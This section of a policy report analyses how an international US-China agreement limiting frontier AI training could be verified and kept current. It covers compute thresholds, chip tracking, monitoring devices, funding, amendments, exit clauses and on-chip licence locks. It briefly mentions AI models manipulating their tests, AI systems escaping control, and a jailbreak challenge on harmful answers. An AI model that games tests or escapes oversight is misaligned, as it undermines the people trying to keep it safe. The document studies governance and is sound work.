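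The Safe AI Forum published a less prescriptive proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It draws on past cooperation between countries and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It also examines how to turn broad aims into claims that someone can check. For example, "we test our models carefully" could become "this model scored below 20 percent on this test before release." Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods could help the two countries agree on such claims, even before they agree on any limits.

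### How a fixed limit on training loosens

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP restricts the amount of computing, but governments care about what the resulting model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year.

If this continued for five years, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to do what had taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, a factor of 3⁵ = 243. If efficiency improved by only 1.3 times a year, the factor would be 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. The table shows both cases and the number of H100s that could do the work of the original 16.

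| Years | 10²⁴ FLOP is worth, at 3 times a year | At 1.3 times a year | H100s that match the original 16, at 3 times a year | At 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.07 | 4.3 |

After five years at the faster rate, the limit would have drifted from its purpose. Inspectors could confirm that every training run was below 10²⁴ FLOP, while developers could legally train models far better than those the agreement was meant to prevent. To keep the limit equally strict, the parties would have to cut it to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the original threshold below which training needed no approval.

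The limit on unmonitored clusters would fail sooner. A single H100 could do the work of the original 16 after about two and a half years at the faster rate, or more than ten years at the slower one. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

The true rate is uncertain. The figure of three comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over five years, that range means the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 20 to 4,000. The paper measured performance by how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous they are.

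Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A schedule that lowered the threshold by a factor of three every January would keep up with steady progress but not with another invention like this, especially if the inventor kept it secret.

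### Whether research limits would slow this down

Nobody has measured how fast efficiency would improve if governments restricted research. The rate of 1.3 times a year only illustrates what successful limits might achieve.

There are reasons to expect some slowdown. Companies would stop publishing new methods and could no longer legally employ large teams to look for them. They also couldn't test promising ideas in large training runs, and methods that work in small models sometimes work less well in big ones.

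But research limits cannot make people forget methods they already know. Iraq built its calutrons from a technique that the United States had abandoned decades earlier, and AI researchers could go back to published ideas that nobody had fully tried. Unmonitored clusters would still be large enough for many experiments. Scher and colleagues also want to allow research on safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars, and that research could produce methods that improve general-purpose models too.

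AI systems could also take over much of the research. The agreement is supposed to stop progress before that happens, because a ban on human research would achieve much less afterwards. Automation would also weaken the checks on people, since fewer people would need to know about a secret project. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one report that year would be over 99 percent. If AI systems did most of the work and only 50 people knew, it would be about 22 percent.

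How long a training limit stays useful would therefore depend heavily on research limits, which are harder to verify than the training limit itself. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but they would struggle to detect a private conversation about a better training method.

### New chips and missing chips

Scher and colleagues state their cluster limit in H100-equivalents, which allows for better hardware. A new chip that trains models four times as fast as an H100 would count as four. However, someone has to set the conversion rate for each new chip, and the rate can depend on the task. Many recent chips gain speed by using less precise numbers, so the same chip might count as two H100s by one measure and five by another. Open Skies members faced a similar problem with digital cameras and took until 2010 to agree on the rules.

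Tracking chips from the factory is easiest while only a few companies can make them, which may change. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply chain. He thought it was probably many years behind. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. These controls may slow China down, but they also give it a reason to build factories that no American company supplies. Inspectors would then need access to those factories too, much as American inspectors once lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk.

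Inspectors may also miss some chips entirely. If a country has a million H100s and inspectors locate 99 percent of them, the missing 10,000 could together perform 5 × 10¹⁸ useful calculations a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the world's total, so it would not shrink as companies built more new ones. Better training methods would make a hidden stock more useful over time, until the chips broke down.

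### Training in many places and computing after training

The limit on clusters assumes that a large training run needs many chips close together, because they have to exchange data constantly. Developers are getting better at spreading training over several sites. If they could link small clusters efficiently over the internet, a hundred clusters of 16 chips would give them 1,600 chips without any one site breaking the limit. Baker and colleagues therefore include large, decentralised collections of chips in what verification has to rule out. Inspectors would need to know how many chips were in each building, who controlled them and whether they were working together.

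The shift of computing from training to inference, which is running a model after it has been trained, could be more damaging. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models work on a question for longer before answering. A company could train a model with slightly less than 10²⁴ FLOP and then let it use a hundred times the usual computing on each hard problem. The model would be more capable, but its training would still be legal.

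Inspectors may also find it harder to tell training from ordinary use. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Producing those attempts takes up much of the computing and looks similar to ordinary use. A sensor that recognised the training patterns of 2025 could misclassify some later training as ordinary use.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan concentrates on training and relies on stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model. After that, governments would have to control how people use the model, which would be more invasive. Baker and colleagues' methods should age better in this respect, because they aim to identify the models, data and code that chips are using for any large-scale purpose. But their paper deals with uses of thousands of chips over several months. If efficiency tripled every year,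 a task that initially took 3,000 chips would take about 12 after five years, putting it outside the paper's scope.

### Flaws in the monitoring devices

The makers of a monitoring device have to protect it against a government that owns the building, employs the staff and may have years to study it. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on securing those layers. A device could pass every test when inspectors install it and later turn out to have a flaw.

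Such a flaw could do more harm than a broken camera at a nuclear plant. If thousands of data centres use the same device, anyone who learns how to fool one can probably fool them all, and the false readings may look normal. The treaty organisation would have to repair every device quickly, while each side checked that the repair did not give the other secret access. If the flaw was in the chips themselves, the owners might have to replace them. Inspectors would also have to decide which past findings they could still trust.

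This is why Baker and colleagues want several largely independent layers. If each of the six had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all six would miss it would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. If one attack defeated all three technical layers, only the three that rely on people would be left, and the chance would rise to 12.5 percent. Those three would probably not be fully independent either, since a government that frightens its staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

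The layers that rely on people are the easiest to start with, and new hardware would not make them obsolete. A treaty organisation could use them while engineers developed the devices and tested them against attack. It would also need to keep these layers running after the devices arrived, which might be hard to justify to governments that had just paid for the devices.

### Whether AI has anything like uranium to measure

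Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without one of these materials, and inspectors can weigh them. A trained AI model is a file that someone could copy and carry out of a data centre, and inspectors who counted the chips afterwards would find none missing.

Supporters of compute limits reply that, for now, inspectors can track chips as they track nuclear material. Developers of the most advanced models need thousands of these expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. Chips are in some ways easier to check than plutonium. They are solid objects with serial numbers, whereas plutonium can stick to the inside of pipes, where it is hard to measure. Inspectors can also repeat a calculation to check the declared result, which they cannot do with a reprocessing plant's past production.

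But inspectors who tried to account for computing would face the same problem of measurement error as the IAEA. Suppose a data centre uses 10,000 H100s for 100 days and performs about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the inspectors' estimate has an error of 1 percent, as in the earlier plutonium example, the error is 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could again meet the IAEA's goals for detection and false alarms only if the undeclared computing were at least 3.29 times the error, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A whole forbidden training run could use less than that, so inspectors would also need other evidence, such as records of the data the chips had exchanged.

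The more serious difference is that the amount of computing that matters keeps changing. The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its significant quantity for decades, because the physics of a bomb does not change. If that amount had fallen by a factor of three every year, it would have dropped to about 33 grams after five years, and the agency would have had to redesign its inspections almost continuously.

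So the reply is right about today's most advanced models, but it gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. It also applies only to making new models. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to look for copies of a file, and nuclear safeguards offer little help with that.

### How long the authors expect their methods to work

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until researchers have solved the main safety problems, which could take decades. They concede that it may not last that long, because a government might start a secret project or decide that someone else had. They thought their plan would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but warned in 2025 that technical changes could undermine it if governments waited.

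Baker and colleagues focus more on when their methods will be ready than on how long they will keep working. They think states could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with relatively little preparation. The chip features and monitoring devices would first need more research and testing by friendly experts trying to break them. Shih and colleagues also say their mechanisms vary in maturity, and they present their work as preparation for more capable systems that may require more ambitious measures.

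Delay could give researchers time to make the devices more secure, but it would also loosen any threshold that negotiators copied from an old proposal. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, governments that adopted the 10²⁴ limit in late 2027 would allow training runs with about nine times the effective compute that Scher and colleagues had in mind in 2025.

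## What an AI agreement would have to provide for money, revision, lapses and exit

Whatever limits negotiators chose, an AI agreement would need rules for updating them, paying the inspectors, and responding if a government turns the inspectors away or leaves. Scher and colleagues drafted treaty articles on most of these points, so we can test their answers against the problems that weakened older regimes.

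### Paying the inspectors

In June 2026 the IAEA had only enough money for about two more months because some of its largest contributors had not paid. An AI inspectorate could be more vulnerable to missed payments. Article III of the draft sets up a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate the monitoring and an Executive Council to oversee it. The Council's members pay all the dues for the regular budget and have to adopt it by consensus. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could block the budget, and together they would owe all of it, compared with 45 percent of the IAEA's.

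Suppose the technical body spends $240 million a year, or $20 million a month, and each of the two countries owes $120 million on 1 January. If one pays on time and the other pays a year late, the money runs out at the end of June. A reserve of one month's spending, the size the IAEA has proposed for itself, would keep the body working until the end of July. To keep working until the late payment arrives, it would need a reserve of $120 million, or half a year's budget.

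It would need to build up that reserve only once, even if the same country always paid a year late, because each January it would receive the other country's current dues and the late payer's dues from the year before. But if a country stopped paying altogether, the reserve would run out after a year.

The table compares yearly dues, which Scher and colleagues propose, with three other designs, which are inferences. The three-year design is based on the Montreal Protocol's fund, whose members agree on a new sum every three years.

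| Design | If one of the two payers is a year late | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dues | Money runs out after six months | The same crisis can happen every year |
| Three years' dues, paid in advance | The other country's $360 million lasts 18 months, so the late money arrives in time | Legislatures often approve money one year at a time |
| Endowment earning 4 percent above inflation | No effect once both have paid in | It needs $6 billion at the start |
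| Yearly fee of $240 on each of a million monitored chips | No effect if the chips' owners pay the body directly | A government can forbid its companies to pay |

The fee suits AI in some ways. Inspectors would already have a list of the chips, and the income would grow with the number they had to check. At 2025 prices, $240 is less than 1 percent of the cost of an H100. A levy on sales of new chips would be less reliable, because its income would fall if the agreement slowed chip production, while inspectors would still have to check the old chips.

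An endowment would protect the inspectors best, but governments that freeze the IAEA's budget are unlikely to pay $6 billion in advance. Three-year payments with a half-year reserve look more realistic. Having more countries pay would also help. If ten countries owed equal shares and one paid a year late, the other nine shares would last until late November.

The agreement also needs a rule for years when the Council cannot agree on a budget. The previous budget could continue automatically, adjusted for inflation and the number of chips. The IAEA mainly penalizes debtors by taking away their vote, which would hardly work in a Council of two because it would leave the other country in sole control.

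### Who could change the rules

Open Skies members took until 2010 to agree on rules for digital cameras, in a commission where any of them could block a decision. The AI draft requires fewer countries to agree. The technical body's director-general proposes changes to definitions and inspection methods, and either Council member can veto these changes. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general can immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of banned research. These emergency changes last 30 days, after which they need the Council's approval.

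Article XIV has a stricter procedure for amendments, which change the agreement's main text or its governance. The Council sends each proposed amendment to all members with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect when the Council agrees to it by consensus. Other members can recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them.

In practice, the United States or China could block almost any lasting update. Suppose the technical body tests a newly trained model, as the draft allows, and finds that a new method needs only a third of the usual computing. The director-general cuts the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²³ the same day. China approves, but an American company is about to start a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If Washington merely withholds its approval, the old limit returns after 30 days.

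China could still stop that run under Article IV, which requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Either country can therefore refuse a particular run even when it cannot change the general limit. But the United States could retaliate by refusing Chinese runs, and a disagreement about one threshold could stop most training in both countries.

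The consensus rule makes it difficult to raise the limits formally, and Scher and colleagues defend it as a protection against pressure to weaken them. But a fixed limit restricts less as training methods improve, so a country that wants looser rules can often get them by blocking every update. One remedy, inferred here and not part of the draft, would be to keep an emergency reduction in force until both Council members vote to reverse it. The members would then have to trust the director-general more than many governments would like.

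Countries outside the Council have the opposite problem, because they cannot block anything and might have to accept new duties they never voted on. The Montreal Protocol can also bind a country to a tighter limit against its will, but every member has a vote. An AI agreement could adopt the protocol's two-thirds majority rule once its Council had more members.

### Whether a review every three years is too slow

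The draft calls for a conference of all members every three years. That would be too long to wait for a new threshold if training efficiency kept tripling every year, but the technical body can set one without waiting for the conference. Even at that rate, efficiency would rise only about 10 percent during a 30-day delay, which is tolerable. The conferences are better suited to slower questions, such as who sits on the Council and who pays. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the three-year interval may need shortening.

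The people who revise a threshold also need a method for choosing the new number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests an expert panel that meets regularly and uses broad tests of what AI models can do. If a new model matches the old record on those tests using 40 percent as much computing, for example, the panel could cut a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to 4 × 10²³. The paper recommends a large safety margin because the tests are still imprecise.

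They also point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's threshold without the full approval of Parliament. But a quick procedure does not determine whether the threshold should go up or down. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that one group of researchers recommended raising the EU's threshold tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU uses its threshold to pick out the most advanced models for extra duties, so it may make sense to raise it as typical models get larger, whereas a ban meant to keep dangerous models from existing has to lower its limit as methods improve. An agreement should therefore state what its threshold is for, or the experts may disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

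Some critics doubt that governments can keep up with AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei's complaint is about policy in general and is not an argument against international agreements. According to Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", eventually together with China.

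Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would require them to slow or stop specified kinds of AI development. Such signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent limit on how fast AI may develop.

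This would save time in a crisis, because the governments would already have agreed on the response. They would still have to agree that a warning sign had appeared, and the evidence would often come from the companies they were supposed to slow down. Numerical triggers would leave less to argue about, but nobody has an accepted measure of how much research an AI system does alone.

The history of arms control partly supports the critics. If an AI treaty took as long to negotiate and ratify as New START, almost two years, AI could change a great deal in the meantime. But once the treaty was in force, its parties could update it quickly if it had a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's for tightening limits.

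### When inspectors cannot get in

American and Russian inspectors stopped work in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never went back. Under an AI agreement, even a short gap of this kind would be too long, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours.

An AI agreement could include a restart date as a safeguard, so that each pause in inspections would end after, say, 30 days unless both sides renewed it. This is an inference from the New START record. A date would not be enough on its own, since Russia still refused inspectors after the New START pause had ended. The agreement would also have to specify what happens at a site while inspectors are shut out.

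The obvious default is to switch the site off. A treaty could require the operator to cut the power within hours of turning inspectors away and keep it off until they return. The automatic deadline is this report's inference. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), explain that outsiders could probably check that the site is off from its power consumption, what they know about its backup generators, and perhaps its heat.

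A government that feared spying or attack would then have an alternative to admitting foreigners. Iran had no such alternative after the bombing of its nuclear sites. The government would lose the use of the chips for a while but could still show that nobody was training a model on them. The rule would disrupt hospital records or bank payments if the same building ran them, so Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips apart from other important computers. A government at war might also refuse to switch off AI that its army was using.

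Article X of the draft has a separate rule for undeclared sites. The Council can order a challenge inspection of a suspected site anywhere in a member's territory, up to 20 times a year in each country. The host has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, officials from another member can search people and vehicles leaving it. But the Council has to agree by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The host also has to approve the inspectors.

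Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, any member can demand such an inspection. An AI agreement could come closer to this by letting an inspection go ahead unless both Council members objected, though this suggestion is again an inference. The change would make the threat of inspection more credible, but it would also open military sites to a rival, and the two governments might therefore refuse to sign.

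### Keeping records that nobody can withhold

Iran kept the recordings from the IAEA's cameras and never released them, which left inspectors with a gap in their records that they could not fill. The AI draft reduces this risk by requiring the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If one country stopped cooperating, the other would still have a full copy of past declarations and inspection results. If the body ran out of money, both would.

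Other members might find this alarming, because the same draft allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone who is building superintelligence. A country that reported the location of its data centres would give two foreign governments a list of possible targets. Iran made a similar complaint about the IAEA, even though the agency's inspectors do not send all their findings to particular governments.

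Some of the most useful records would stay at the data centre anyway, because inspectors are not allowed to remove data from it. Ansari describes a possible remedy, in which chips regularly save a copy of the model during training, compute a short digital fingerprint of it, and send only the fingerprint to a server that inspectors trust. If the owner later releases the full records, inspectors can recompute the fingerprints to check whether anyone has altered the files. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the model. The method still needs research, and it does not help if the owner destroys the records.

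The breakdowns of the two American Open Skies aircraft suggest that spare equipment would prevent some gaps in monitoring. If a sensor in a data centre is out of order 5 percent of the time, inspectors lose about 18 days of readings a year. With two sensors that fail independently, they lose less than one day. The sensors should come from different makers, since a shared flaw could disable both. An inspectorate short of money would probably cut spares first, so the agreement would have to require them.

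### A permanent agreement or a five-year one

New START's limits and inspection rights ended on the same day because the treaty reached its final date. North Korea left the NPT on one day's notice and kept its plutonium. Scher and colleagues try to prevent both outcomes, while Finke accepts a fixed end date to make an agreement easier to sign.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
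| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
| Chips of a country that leaves | Removed or permanently disabled | No special rule |
| How limits loosen | Leaders decide that the danger has passed | A new organisation proposes conditions for raising them |

Scher and colleagues want an unlimited term because nobody knows how long it will take to make very advanced AI safe. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. If making AI safe turned out to be easier than expected, leaders could end the agreement.

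The exit rule in Article XV reflects the fear that one departure would restart the race. A departing country has 12 months to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After that, other members may still use force against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

A small country might give up its chips when it left, but a great power that left to build advanced AI would probably keep them, and the other countries would have to accept this or attack it. Scher and colleagues admit that their rule goes further than the older treaties they know of, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea. The rule may still be useful, because a refusal to give up the chips would reveal the country's intentions well before its notice period ended.

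Finke proposes a shorter notice period for a different reason, which is that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and members would need time to respond. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took around four months. If members had to give 12 months' notice, a government that gave notice on the first day of such a project would still be bound by the limits for about eight months after the data centre opened. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

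Finke supports this last point partly with the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but the appendix gets that treaty's history wrong. According to the appendix, Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period. Japan actually gave notice in December 1934, less than 13 years after the signing, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936, the earliest date its text allowed. The case is therefore poor evidence that a treaty lasts longer when its members cannot leave early. Finke also gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three. Neither error affects the argument for choosing four months, which is based on construction times.

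### Conditions for raising the limits

Finke's main addition is the relaxation condition, a test members must pass before the limit on training goes up a step. The agreement would set up an organisation at the start to work out these conditions while the limits were in force. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

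A good condition should be accurate, meaning that members can meet it only if the danger has fallen. It should also be easy to verify, leave governments enough freedom, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first and freedom second. These aims conflict. Everyone can verify that five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer.

More specific tests can also mislead. Finke cites an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had required only the first test, members would have raised the limit too soon. Members could instead wait for a long period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident.

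The five-year deadline also creates an incentive problem. A company that expects the agreement to end can prepare for the period afterward, and the country furthest along in preparing has the least reason to extend the agreement.

One argument for accepting only a short halt is that AI systems could soon do much of the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the hard problems, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy. Neither side can show how long the research will take, so any fixed term is a guess. Finke's two-year extension allows for some error in that guess, but not for research that takes decades.

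Others worry that permanent limits invite abuse. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse central control of AI chips and the tracking of researchers. They answer that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligent system, which would concentrate power much more. This is a reason to have an agreement if such systems are close, but it does not explain why the power to track researchers should have no end date.

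Inspections could outlast the limits. Members could renew the training limits and the controls on researchers every five years, while declarations and visits to data centres continued indefinitely. Governments could then drop a limit they no longer wanted and still monitor each other's data centres. Under the INF Treaty, the limits continued after the inspections ended, so members had no inspectors left when they later argued about a new missile. The proposal to make inspections outlast the limits is an inference from that record.

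### Chips that need joint permission to run

Finke assumes that no country can switch off another's chips. Scher and colleagues mention ways to make this possible, including killswitches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave them out of their draft.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a lock that could be built from thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip. Each circuit would regularly produce a random number and send it, usually through the chip's owner, to an authority that holds a secret key. The authority would use the key to create a licence that works only for that number. If a circuit received no new licence, it would block the part of the chip it controls, and the chip's calculations would go wrong. A missing chip would therefore stop working even in a shielded room that no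 "off" signal could reach. According to Ansari, 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

A licence could also cover a set amount of work, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. A licence for 1.3 × 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 30 days. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests requiring licences only for particular activities, such as very large training runs, so that ordinary use could continue without them.

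Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply the idea to treaties. Several governments would have to sign every change to the rules built into the chips, and each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months. If the governments could not all agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so that no single government could use the threat of expiry to get its way. A majority of two governments is both of them, so the United States and China would need at least one more country or organisation to share the decision.

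Governments could abuse such a system. The United States or China might refuse licences during a tariff dispute, for example. A thief who stole the keys could also threaten chips around the world. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting small clusters and approved uses run permanently without new permission, and keeping the locks out of personal devices.

Locked chips probably would not make an agreement more stable than inspections alone. If one side secretly found a way around the locks, the other would fall behind while it unlocked its own chips. Under an agreement that relied on inspections, the side that had complied could resume training as soon as it discovered the cheating.

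In Aarne and Petrie's model, governments might also stay in an agreement without locks. If the present balance of power is worth 100, winning the AI race 150, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0, then breaking the agreement first with a 75 percent chance of winning would be worth 112.5 without any risk of catastrophe. A risk of about 11 percent would lower that to 100, the same as staying in, and Aarne and Petrie estimate the risk at about 10 percent. But the result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If winning were worth 300, the risk would have to be about 56 percent to cancel the gain from breaking the agreement.

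The locks are also years away. Ansari classifies joint approval of training runs as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one government does not answer a request. On-chip controls in general would need 18 months to four years of development and about four more years to come into wide use. If work began now, they would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A five-year agreement that started in 2027 would have ended by then, and even a permanent one would have to rely on inspectors and power meters at first.
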